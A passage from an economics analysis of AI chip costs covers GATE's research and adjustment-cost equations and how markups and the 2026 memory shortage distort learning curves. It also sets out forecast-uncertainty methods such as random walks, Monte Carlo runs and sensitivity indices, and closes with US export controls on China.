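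There is demand for faster chip design. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes design teams under pressure to cut validation, the checking of a design, from years to months, because a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars. It also reports that design costs rise with each new node while the pool of engineers shrinks. Under those conditions, some extra research money goes into higher salaries, which supports a low λ for spending. Tools that make each engineer more productive also become more valuable.

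Faster chip design matters much more if AI shortens every design cycle rather than just one. Suppose a new generation of chips arrives every 24 months and performance per dollar grows 32% a year, the long-run rate. If AI brings one generation forward by three months, buyers get every later improvement three months sooner, but growth stays at 32%. If AI shortens every cycle to 21 months and each generation brings the same improvement as before, growth rises to 37%. Evidence that AI had saved time on a single chip would not be enough to tell these cases apart.

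### What doubling research spending would do

GATE's equation can show how much the returns to research matter for a cost forecast. Suppose performance per dollar starts out growing at GATE's rate of 27.5% a year, β is 0.0769, and there is no ceiling. If research spending stays level, or doubles today and then stays level, performance per dollar after t years is

A = (1 + 0.0769 × 0.275 × m × t)^(1/0.0769)

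relative to today. The multiplier m is 1 without the increase and 2^λ with it. With λ at 0.14, GATE's default, doubling the spending speeds up research by 10%. With λ at 0.4, it speeds up research by 32%. These values correspond to an r of 1.8 and 5.2.

| Research spending | Cost of $100 of computing after 5 years | After 10 years | Years until it costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays level | $27 | $8.25 | 20 |
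| Doubles, λ = 0.14 | $24 | $6.56 | 18 |
| Doubles, λ = 0.4 | $18 | $4.07 | 15 |

If hardware research spending doubles, then after ten years a dollar buys 26% more computing than it otherwise would with λ at 0.14, and about twice as much with λ at 0.4. GATE puts current spending at about $100 billion a year, with a tenfold uncertainty either way, so doubling it would cost another $100 billion a year. At the 2025 level of AI chip sales, about $196 billion, the gain in the tenth year would be worth around $50 billion with the lower λ and $200 billion with the higher one. Counting only AI chips, that year's gain would therefore cover that year's extra spending with the higher λ but not with the lower one.

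Delays reduce the early benefits of research. If new research takes two years to reach the chips on sale, the five-year cost with λ at 0.4 is $21 instead of $18, which cuts the saving by more than a third.

Forecasts that use the same r can still differ, because r describes the very long run. In the higher case, doubling research spending eventually multiplies performance per dollar by 37 relative to no extra spending, but only by 2 after ten years. If λ is instead 1, as in Bloom and colleagues' main calculations, and β is 0.19, r is still 5.2, but the ten-year multiple is 4.7. For a forecast of about ten years, λ therefore matters at least as much as r, and it is harder to estimate from past data.

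## Adding capacity limits and supplier market power

Experience curves and research equations predict what computing power costs to make, but buyers pay a price, and the price can go up in a year when engineers get better at making chips. To forecast it, a modeller has to add two terms:

price = unit cost × markup + scarcity premium

Unit cost falls with experience and research, and rises when inputs get more expensive.

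The markup is the multiple of unit cost that a supplier would charge if it could make as many chips as it liked. It depends on how easily buyers can switch to another supplier. If a 1% price rise reduces the supplier's sales by ε%, the most profitable markup is ε/(ε − 1). When ε is 2, the supplier charges twice its unit cost and has a gross margin of 50%. When ε is 1.33, it charges four times its unit cost and has a margin of 75%. A good rival chip raises ε and so lowers the markup.

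The scarcity premium is the extra amount buyers pay when the supplier can't make enough chips. It rises when demand grows faster than capacity, and falls when new factories open or demand weakens.

Suppose a chip costs $7,000 to make, the markup is 4 and the scarcity premium is $7,000, so the price is 4 × $7,000 + $7,000 = $35,000. Over the next year, better yields cut the cost by 10%, to $6,300, but demand grows faster than capacity and the premium doubles. The price is now 4 × $6,300 + $14,000 = $39,200, a rise of 12% even though the chip costs less to make.

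Company accounts don't separate the markup from the premium, since both are part of the gross margin. A supplier's premium also becomes part of its customer's cost. When SK hynix charges more for scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Nvidia's unit cost goes up, although the memory may be no harder to make. The modeller therefore has to decide which firm's cost the equation starts from.

### How *GATE* limits the growth of compute

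Epoch AI's *GATE* model includes a form of scarcity but no markup. A single planner makes all the investment decisions, which spares Epoch AI from having to model how chip markets work. The planner pays an adjustment cost, the extra cost of expanding faster than the normal pace. If x is the computing power added in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock, then the planner pays the ordinary price multiplied by

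[(1 + a·x)^χ − 1] / (χ·a·x)

The default values are 4 for the exponent χ and two years for the timescale a. With these values, adding 10% to the stock in a year costs 1.3 times the ordinary price per unit, adding 50% costs 3.75 times, and adding 100% costs ten times.

The timescale comes from a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which typically took 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. The exponent is closer to a guess. Epoch AI uses 2 for ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and argues that the exponent for chips should be much higher because their supply chain relies on specialised equipment and materials that are hard to scale up. It gives 3 to 5 for the chip exponent and one to four years for the timescale.

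The next table shows how these ranges affect the growth of compute. It starts from *GATE*'s other defaults: spending of $200 billion a year, 10^18 operations a year per dollar, a stock of 10^28 operations a year, and depreciation of 30% a year. The product of spending and performance per dollar then grows 2.5-fold a year, about the recent rate for AI chips.

| Exponent | Timescale | Price multiple when adding 100% in a year | Initial growth of the stock, per year | Stock after five years (default = 1) |
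|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 years | 10 | 2.7-fold | 1 |
| 3 | 2 years | 4.3 | 5.3-fold | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2 years | 24 | 1.9-fold | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1 year | 3.8 | 5.5-fold | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4 years | 39 | 1.7-fold | 0.30 |

Varying one parameter within Epoch AI's range changes the stock after five years by up to a factor of nine. The growth rates, however, converge. In every row the stock ends up growing 2.5-fold a year, in line with spending and performance per dollar, so in the long run the two parameters affect how much compute there is but not how fast it grows. (These calculations hold spending fixed. In the full model, the planner would also respond to a higher adjustment cost by changing how much to invest and when.)

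The default growth of 2.7-fold a year is realistic, but only because a very small starting stock is offset by very steep adjustment costs. At the ordinary price, $200 billion would buy 20 times the starting stock in one year. The stock is small because Epoch AI cut outside estimates by about a factor of ten, reasoning that much of the world's hardware would not be available for AI. With a stock of 10^29, the top of its range, and the same adjustment costs, initial growth would be only 24% a year. A change to the stock therefore requires revisiting the adjustment-cost exponent too.

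*GATE* also bases its ordinary price on the H100's, about $40,000. That price already included Nvidia's large margin and any premium buyers paid for scarcity, so the adjustment cost partly double-counts them.

A smaller problem is in an appendix example, where about 70% of an investment is lost to adjustment costs when the exponent is 2, the timescale is one year and spending equals the value of the stock. The equation gives a loss of 27%, so the 70% may be the share that remains.

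The biggest limitation for price forecasting is that the adjustment cost depends only on how much computing power the planner adds now, relative to the total stock. So it can't represent a shortage of one component, the effect of long-term contracts, or a shortage that ends once factories catch up. Even if the stock stops growing, the planner has to replace the 30% that depreciates each year, which at the default values always costs about 2.3 times the ordinary price.

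### The memory shortage of 2026

Contract prices for ordinary memory (DRAM) rose 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026). TrendForce later put the increases at about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, according to ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026). If prices rise another 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, as TrendForce expects, they would end the year at more than five times their level at the end of 2025.

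AI demand is a large part of the cause. HBM takes up about four times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, so each factory line that switches to HBM cuts the supply of ordinary memory by far more than it adds in HBM.

UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects memory shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter as manufacturers add capacity and move to more advanced processes. An experience curve fitted to 2026 memory prices would give a negative learning rate, even though manufacturers did not get worse at making memory.

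#### What happened to Nvidia's prices

In August, companies that build servers for Microsoft, Google, Oracle and others told customers that systems with Nvidia's chips would in many cases cost over 15% more from early 2027, according to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg. The report, *Nvidia customers face AI server price hikes of more than 15%* (The Business Times), presents this as a sign of the memory makers' leverage, since even Nvidia, with a gross margin of 75%, could not avoid raising its prices.

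A few days later Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, spoke of "extreme pricing conditions" in memory. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'; Sees Margins Falling To 71%* (2026) reports that Kress expected the gross margin to fall to 74% in the quarter to October and 71% to 72% in the next quarter, then recover to between 72% and 73% in the following financial year as the price rises took effect. Nvidia's results show a higher margin for the October quarter, 74.8%, but NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that in November Kress still forecast a low of 71% to 72%.

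These figures can be used to estimate how much of the price rise comes from higher costs. A system that sells for $100,000 at a 75% margin costs $25,000 to make. If the price rises by 15% and the margin settles at 72.5%, the cost must be about $31,600. Higher input costs therefore account for $6,600 of the $15,000 price rise, or less than half. Nvidia earns the other $8,400, even though its markup falls from 4 to about 3.6 times cost. This estimate is rough because the margin covers all of Nvidia's products and the reported price rises vary with the chip and the amount of memory.

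Nvidia could raise prices by more than its costs rose because it had more orders than it could fill. In August its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that supply would allow growth of about 70% in the following year, while customers' forecasts implied that demand would double, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026). If both figures referred to numbers of systems, and each 1% price rise cut demand by 1%, prices would have to rise by 18% to bring demand down to supply. If each 1% price rise cut demand by only 0.5%, prices would have to rise by 38%.

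A supplier that raises its prices by less than this has to ration its chips, and part of the shortage then appears as longer waiting times and higher rental prices. Rental prices for some Nvidia chips more than doubled between January and October 2026, so Nvidia's own prices probably understate the shortage.

#### How long the shortage might last

Nvidia is preparing for a long shortage. Its commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

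TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (August 2026) has the most dramatic forecast. It puts memory, including flash storage, at 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending grows by 50%. For every $100 these companies spend in 2026, their spending on memory would rise from $47 to $102 in 2027, and their spending on everything else would fall from $53 to $48. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in the financial year covering most of 2027, which is hard to reconcile with this forecast because most of what Nvidia charges is not for memory.

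TrendForce's later forecasts are more moderate. In November it expected quarterly DRAM price rises to shrink from 5–10% at the start of 2027 to 0–5% in the second half, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). It also expected the newest type of HBM to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. That is below Bernstein's $53 but well above the $15 in Epoch AI's estimate for the B200. At those prices, the 288 gigabytes in one of Nvidia's Rubin chips would cost between $6,900 and $12,700.

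By late November TrendForce expected contract prices to start falling in early 2028, or in the last quarter of 2027 if demand for servers weakens sooner. UDN's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* (2026) lists reasons including new memory capacity, limits on electricity, possible changes in US data-centre policy and new US export rules. Long-term contracts will slow price changes, because nearly half of DRAM purchases now have a price cap.

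Chip designers can respond by using less memory. ITHome reports that Nvidia is considering HBM stacks of eight layers instead of twelve for its Rubin Ultra chip. Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply would be enough for 50% more chips. Memory in the shorter stacks would cost 10% to 20% more per gigabit, but the memory cost per chip would still fall by 20% to 27%. Peak operations per dollar could then improve even though the chip would be worse at memory-intensive work.

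### Selling cheaply to gain experience

Learning by doing can also push prices down, below the level that would earn the most profit today. Each wafer a foundry makes now lowers its future costs, so it pays to cut the price, sell more and learn faster. In the model that Goldberg and colleagues used to estimate learning in foundries,

price = markup × (current unit cost − value of future savings)

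The savings are largest when a technology is new and shrink as experience builds up. They are also smaller if a foundry can learn a lot from its competitors' output, because it then has less reason to pay for experience of its own.

To measure this discount, Goldberg and colleagues solved the model again with foundries that still learned but ignored the future benefit when choosing how much to sell. Taiwan's prices were a median of 9.1% higher, and its profit margins were 8.6 percentage points higher. The effect on prices was smaller everywhere else, from 2.2% in Japan to 6.0% in the United States. Goldberg and colleagues attribute Taiwan's large discount to its technological lead, since the first foundry to use a technology can't learn it from anyone else.

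A discount that fades over time makes learning look slower than it is. Suppose a foundry's normal price would fall from $100 to $80 as its output doubles, because its costs fall by 20%. If it starts with a discounted price of $91.70 and drops the discount by the time output has doubled, buyers see a fall of only about 13%. A curve fitted to prices would then give a learning rate of 13% instead of 20%.

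The exact size of the 9.1% is doubtful, because the model that produced it implies margins far below those TSMC reported. The estimate also covers 2004 to 2019. A foundry whose production lines are full can't gain extra experience by cutting its price, because it can't make any more wafers. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were full in late 2026, so it probably had little reason to cut prices there to gain experience. The effect on the price of a finished AI chip is small in any case, since 9.1% of the B200's $900 of logic is about $80.

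### When a falling margin looks like learning

Changes in Nvidia's margin could distort a learning curve much more. Suppose a chip always costs $10,000 to make. It sells for $40,000 at a gross margin of 75% and for $20,000 at 50%. If a strong competitor forces Nvidia's margin down from 75% to 50%, the price halves without any learning.

If cumulative output doubled during that time, a curve fitted to prices would give a learning rate of 50%. If output quadrupled, the rate would be 29%. The true rate is zero in both cases, so forecasts based on either estimate would be badly wrong. At 29%, the forecast price would fall to $10,000 when output next quadrupled, leaving no margin, and to $5,000 when it quadrupled again, which is half of what the chip costs to make.

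Without a scarcity premium, the size of the error is easy to write down. If the markup falls at rate f while cumulative output grows at rate g, then

estimated b = true b + f/g

A rising markup can make the fitted f negative and hide real learning. For example, if production cost falls by 20% with each doubling of output, a chip that cost $10,000 to make costs $6,400 after two doublings. If the margin rises from 50% to 75% of the price over the same period, the price goes from $20,000 to $25,600. A curve fitted to those prices would show costs rising by 13% with each doubling.

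Time trends have the same weakness. At the long-run rate of 32% a year, performance per dollar improves 16-fold in ten years. If a lower margin also halves the price once, the improvement is 32-fold, which looks like a steady trend of 41% a year. Over two years, the same halving would raise the apparent rate from 32% to 87% a year.

Nvidia's margin has been fairly steady, at 73.4% in the quarter to October 2025 and 74.8% a year later. At margins this high, though, even that increase of 1.4 percentage points raises the price by almost 6% if the unit cost stays the same.

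### Data that would separate the terms

The most direct solution is to measure unit cost without using prices. Yields, wafer output and labour hours show whether a factory is improving, regardless of what its customers pay. Estimates built up from a chip's components, like Epoch AI's for the B200, remove the designer's margin but still include the margins of the memory makers and the foundry. Nvidia publishes a single gross margin for the whole company, so analysts have to estimate the margin on any particular chip. A government that could demand cost accounts for each product from both Nvidia and the memory makers would have a large advantage over outside analysts.

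Without cost data, economists can estimate the markup from how buyers respond to prices. They need prices to change for reasons unrelated to demand, since otherwise strong demand for a chip can be mistaken for buyers not minding a higher price. Goldberg and colleagues use local wages and each foundry's past output to isolate such changes. They also allow markups to fall as competitors enter, and demand to be unusually strong when a technology is new, because both could make prices fall over time without any learning. A similar study of AI chips would need the quantities and prices of individual orders, which Nvidia and its customers rarely publish.

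Scarcity also shows up as factories running at full capacity, longer delivery times, and spot prices rising above contract prices. Comparing products helps too, because a memory shortage should raise the price of every chip that uses HBM, roughly in proportion to how much it contains. A higher Nvidia markup would affect only Nvidia's chips. The price rises reported in August depend on how much memory a system has, which fits a shortage, but they cover only Nvidia's systems. Prices for AMD's chips and Google's TPUs over the same months would be a better test.

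If memory prices do fall in 2028, modellers will have another chance to separate the effects of scarcity from those of learning. A price rise caused by scarcity should reverse as new memory factories open, while any cost reduction that engineers achieved during the shortage should last. A modeller with only a price series would need data from before and after prices start to fall to tell the two apart. A curve fitted only to the years of falling prices would overstate learning as badly as one fitted to 2026 would understate it.

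## Measuring how uncertain the forecast is

Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for growth in performance per dollar, 36% to 66% a year, compounds over five years to a gain of between 4.7-fold and 12.6-fold. The forecast is less certain than this range implies, because the interval covers only doubt about the average growth rate from 2023 to 2025, and compounding it assumes that growth will match that average for five more years. The range leaves out future shocks, such as another memory shortage. It also takes the time trend as given, so it leaves out structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about which equation is right.

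### A formula for the forecast error

To allow for future shocks, a forecaster can treat the logarithm of performance per dollar as a random walk with drift. Each quarter it changes by an average amount μ plus a random shock with standard deviation σ:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + shock

Shocks persist in this model. If a shortage pushes performance per dollar below its trend this quarter, the next quarter starts from the lower level.

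A forecaster who has seen m quarterly changes estimates μ by averaging them. A forecast for τ quarters ahead can then go wrong in two ways:

error = τ × (μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the next τ shocks

The average of m independent changes has a variance of σ²/m. The error in the trend builds up over τ quarters, which multiplies its variance by τ² and gives σ²τ²/m. The future shocks have a combined variance of σ²τ. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

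variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Epoch AI's series covers 12 quarters, which gives 11 quarterly changes. For a forecast 20 quarters ahead, future shocks contribute 20 to the bracket and uncertainty about the trend contributes 400/11, or about 36. Uncertainty about the trend contributes more than future shocks whenever the forecast period is longer than the period covered by the data.

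Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply a σ of about 0.096, so the standard deviation of the five-year error is 0.096 × √56, or about 0.72 in logarithms. Because σ is itself an estimate from 11 changes, the interval should come from the Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. The result is a central forecast of 5.4-fold with a 90% range of 1.5-fold to 20-fold. (The central forecast is below Epoch AI's 7.3-fold because an average of quarterly changes depends only on the first and last quarters, between which growth was about 40% a year.)

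### Testing the formula on old forecasts

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested this formula on 53 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, transistors and memory chips. They used hindcasting, which means making forecasts as if from a past date and checking them against what happened. Using six years of data at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. To pool the results, they divided each forecast error by the technology's estimated σ.

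The errors grew with the forecast horizon in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The likely reason is that shocks are correlated, so a bad year tends to follow a bad year. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. For long forecasts based on long records, this multiplies the variance by about

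(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

Farmer and Lafond chose a θ of 0.63, which gives a multiplier of 1.9, because it makes the formula match the errors well. When they estimated θ directly from each technology's data, the average was about 0.25, and the formula then predicted errors that were too small.

Lafond and colleagues derived a similar formula for the experience curve. If cumulative output grew steadily at rate r in the past and will grow at rate r′ in future, then

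variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + (τ²/m) × (r′/r)²)

With constant growth, this formula is the same as the one for a time trend, but the second term shrinks if growth slows. If growth in cumulative computing power slowed from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the 36 in the example above would fall to about 7. An experience curve then gives a narrower range as well as a lower forecast, but the narrower range is justified only if production actually lowers the cost.

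Lafond and colleagues tested the two equations in hindcasts of 51 technologies. The equations usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, and the experience curve did only slightly better. They set the carry-over of shocks at 0.19, the average of their direct estimates. This multiplies the variance by about 1.4. Values near 0.4 fitted the errors better, but the best value changed with the amount of past data they used, which suggests that the model is not quite right.

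Both sets of tests may make the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster can't know in advance which technologies will keep improving. Progress also tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. However, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) report in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that renewable costs have so far mostly stayed within the method's 95% intervals.

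A forecaster with little data on AI chips can use these results. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have noisier costs, with a yearly σ of roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. The long-run trend of 32% a year, or 0.28 in logarithms, gives a σ of 0.23. The last row of the table uses this value and assumes a record of 12 yearly changes.

| Basis of the five-year forecast | Central gain | 90% range |
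|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's interval, compounded | 7.3-fold | 4.7 to 12.6 |
| Random walk from 12 quarters, independent shocks | 5.4-fold | 1.5 to 20 |
| The same, with θ = 0.63 | 5.4-fold | 0.9 to 31 |
| Long-run trend, borrowed σ, θ = 0.63 | 4.0-fold | 1.1 to 15 |

The third row means that the 12 quarters alone can't rule out a fall in performance per dollar over five years. Even that range could be too narrow, because successive quarterly changes in Epoch AI's series have a correlation of about 0.6, and a θ of 0.63 implies only 0.45. The last row is the best starting point of the four, because it draws on several chip generations and on the record of other technologies.

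### When the equation is in doubt

All these ranges assume that one equation is right. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six equations by using earlier data to predict later, already known costs for 62 technologies. Wright's law predicted best, with the time trend close behind. Among five of the six, the choice of equation affected the size of the errors only about a tenth as much as the choice of technology.

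The exception was the equation that includes both experience and time, which fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. A mixture of learning and outside progress is still the best default for chips. A forecaster can use this mixture without estimating both effects from one short series, either by taking the share of outside progress from other evidence or by trying a range of shares.

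One way to handle several plausible equations is to average them, giving more weight to those that have forecast better. If Eᵢ is the mean squared error of equation i in hindcasts, a simple choice is to make its weight wᵢ proportional to 1/Eᵢ. With errors of 0.20 and 0.25, for example, two equations get weights of 56% and 44%. The variance of the combined forecast is

Σ wᵢ × [σᵢ² + (forecastᵢ − average forecast)²]

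where σᵢ is the standard deviation of equation i's own error. The second term adds the disagreement between the equations. Suppose one equation predicts a 7.3-fold gain and another 2.4-fold, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 in logarithms. With equal weights, the combined standard deviation is 0.75.

Averaging the forecasts produces the single distribution that a budget or an economic model needs, and it stops a forecaster from picking whichever equation gives the most convenient answer. But the weights are based on past data. While output grows steadily, the time trend and the experience curve make nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same weights, even if one of them would be very wrong after a slowdown. Nagy and colleagues note that production rarely fell much in their data. The average can also be a value that neither equation predicts, such as the 4.2-fold in the example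 above.

The alternative is to report the forecasts side by side. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) argue for this in *The structure of technological learning*, using the example of electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen. They estimate how much the world would have to spend to halve the cost of one type's core, from $600 to $300 per kilowatt, at a learning rate of 20%. The total is about $60 billion if production of an older and much more common type counts towards the learning, but about $3 billion if only the type's own production counts, because it starts from a small base and its output doubles quickly.

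Part of this twentyfold gap comes from using the same learning rate in both cases. The three foundry learning rates, from 4.5% to 22.3%, show that the estimated rate depends on whose output counts as experience. Atouife and Jenkins had little choice, because there are few data to estimate a separate rate for a new technology from. Anyone modelling chips should re-estimate the rate for each version of the model, which will probably make the forecasts differ by less.

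Forecasting a technology's total cost directly sometimes gives much the same result as forecasting its parts separately, but a forecaster has to run both versions to find out. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast the costs of solar and wind power by splitting each into parts. For solar, the result was close to that of a simple experience curve, because the parts had been getting cheaper at similar rates. For wind, it was very different, because turbines had become cheaper while the other costs of building a wind farm had not, which limits how far the total can fall.

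Averaging the equations' forecasts is reasonable for predicting what computing power will cost in 2031. The equations should stay separate when judging a policy that changes how much a country produces or what its engineers can learn from abroad, because they disagree about how those changes affect cost.

### Running a Monte Carlo forecast

A Monte Carlo run combines many sources of uncertainty by recalculating the forecast thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs. A small model of chip costs could use

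gain = τ × T × [s + (1 − s) × k] + shocks

where the gain is the rise in the logarithm of performance per dollar after τ years. T is the past yearly trend, and s is the share of it due to outside progress. The ratio k is the future growth rate of cumulative output divided by its past growth rate. When s is 1 this is a time trend, and when s is 0 it is an experience curve, so drawing s at random covers the choice between them.

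1. Give every uncertain input a distribution, and write down the evidence for it.
2. If past data tie two inputs together, draw one and calculate the other from it.
3. Draw one value of each input and one series of yearly shocks, calculate the gain, and store it with the inputs.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, then report the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles.
5. Run the same procedure from several past dates. About nine in ten outcomes should fall inside the 90% ranges.

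*Measured from the feed* (2026), a forecast of the energy that AI video generation will use, draws 10,000 samples and publishes the random seed so that others can reproduce them. It keeps some inputs fixed, including the mix of chips, so its forecast range doesn't reflect uncertainty about those inputs.

The first step is the hardest and the easiest to abuse. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, warn that modellers may narrow the input ranges when honest ranges give an inconveniently wide result. Some inputs also have hardly any data. The studies of chip manufacturing, for instance, give no learning rate for advanced packaging. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a way to estimate missing learning rates. Experts have a poor record of forecasting costs directly, but they can judge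 how complex a component is and how much customising it needs. The modeller then uses the learning rates of components with similar ratings. When researchers tried this on three energy technologies, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs.

For example, the long-run trend has a T of 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.067 (σ/√m, with σ = 0.23 and m = 12 yearly changes). Suppose s can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and cumulative output grows between 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold a year so far. If yearly shocks are independent, the five-year gain is about 3.3-fold, with a 90% range of roughly 1.2-fold to 9-fold.

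### Ranking the inputs

A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs cause the uncertainty. Saltelli and colleagues recommend measures based on variance. The simplest is the first-order index, the fraction by which the variance of the forecast would fall, on average, if the forecaster learned the true value of one input. The forecaster can estimate it from a Monte Carlo run by sorting the results by that input, dividing them into about 50 groups and averaging the gain in each group. The index is the variance of the group averages divided by the variance of all the results.

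For the example above, a direct calculation gives these shares.

| Input | Share of variance, 5 years | Share of variance, 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks | 70% | 54% |
| Past trend (T) | 22% | 33% |
| Share due to outside progress (s) | 3% | 5% |
| Future growth in output (k) | 3% | 5% |
| Interactions between inputs | 2% | 2% |

The ranking of the inputs depends on the question, so s can still matter. A government may care more about how much extra progress it would get if output grew 2.5-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold. The same shocks affect both cases and cancel out, so s accounts for about 81% of the variance in the difference. A modeller comparing policies should therefore rank the inputs by their effect on the difference between the policies' outcomes.

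Many modellers instead change one input at a time and hold the rest at their central values, which misses interactions. If the example starts from a pure time trend with steady growth, s and k are both 1 and the five-year gain is 4.0-fold. Changing s to 0 alone has no effect, because output is still growing as before. Slowing the growth in output alone has no effect either, because output doesn't influence cost in a time trend. Changing both together cuts the gain to 1.8-fold, even though neither input appears to matter when changed separately.

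The problem gets worse as a model gains inputs. Saltelli and colleagues calculate that with ten inputs, changing one at a time leaves more than 99.75% of the space of possible combinations unexplored. They think modellers still use this method partly because the results are easy to interpret, and partly because changing many inputs at once is more likely to make a model crash. They consider the crashes a reason to change many inputs at once, since crashes reveal errors in the model.

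When inputs are correlated, first-order indices no longer divide the variance into separate shares. Shapley effects, which come from game theory, still do. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that these effects are positive and add up to one because they split the influence of correlated inputs among those inputs. According to *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025), calculating them takes many model runs or a fast approximation of the model. For a model with four inputs, it is simpler to choose independent inputs.

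### Common errors

Collecting data more often does little to make up for a short record. If Epoch AI published its three years of figures monthly, there would be about 35 changes instead of 11, but the forecast would cover 60 monthly steps instead of 20 quarterly ones. Each monthly shock would have a third of the variance of a quarterly one, so dividing the bracket in the formula by three converts it back to quarterly units, and the result is 54, compared with 56 for quarterly data. Monthly data would improve the estimate of σ, but a better estimate of the trend requires a longer history.

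Drawing correlated parameters independently can produce forecasts that don't fit past progress. A time trend of 49% a year could explain all the recent progress on its own, and so could an experience curve with b at 0.44. If the two effects are drawn separately, some draws will include both in full, which implies growth of 122% a year, and others will include almost none of either. Drawing the total trend first and then how it divides between the two effects, as in the example above, avoids this problem.

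Ignoring correlation can also make a range too narrow. Suppose a chip has five parts of equal cost, each uncertain by 20%. The total is uncertain by about 9% if the errors are independent, but by the full 20% if they all have the same cause. The same applies to forecasts for several companies' chips, since a memory shortage raises costs for all of them at once.

A fixed path for demand leaves out a feedback central to Way and colleagues' model, in which investment lowers a technology's cost, which makes further investment more attractive. Suppose b is 0.44 and each 1% price cut raises sales by 1%. If outside progress is faster than expected by 0.10 a year, costs fall faster by 0.10/(1 − 0.44), or about 0.18 a year, because cheaper chips sell more and add experience. A model with a fixed sales forecast would give only 0.10, and would also understate the effect of slower progress than expected.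 The Monte Carlo example has the same flaw because it draws the growth in output without regard to price. A fuller version would draw the strength of demand and calculate each year's sales from that year's price.

The last error is to treat one product generation as a trend. About 84% of the growth in Epoch AI's series came during the four quarters of the switch to Blackwell, starting with the last quarter of 2024, so for estimating a trend the series contains closer to one observation than to 11. A forecaster could instead model the generations directly, sampling how often a new one arrives and how much it improves performance per dollar. Over five years, two generations that are each 1.5 times as good as the last would give a 2.3-fold gain, while three that are each 2.5 times as good would give nearly 16-fold.

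## Testing whether export controls cause innovation

In the forecasts so far, outside progress continues whatever governments do. But an export control could change the pace of progress in the restricted country by changing how much research its firms do and how productive that research is. Economists who have tested this on US controls against China disagree about whether innovation rises or falls.

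### The controls in December 2026

The most advanced AI chip that the United States lets Nvidia sell to China is the H200, from the generation before Blackwell. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has reviewed applications to export chips of this class case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the chips must first be tested in the United States, where a 25% tariff applies to advanced chips meant for foreign customers. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China, though it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

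A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also covers chips outside China. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is the capacity of about 760 H100s. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to six countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, now need licences, with some exceptions.

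Most of the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment date from December 2024 or earlier. That month's rule tightened controls on high-bandwidth memory and equipment and extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and the best of its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines since 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that American toolmakers can't service equipment in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. In April 2026 the Commerce Department told toolmakers to halt some shipments to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, according to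 The Straits Times' *US orders chip equipment makers to halt some shipments*.

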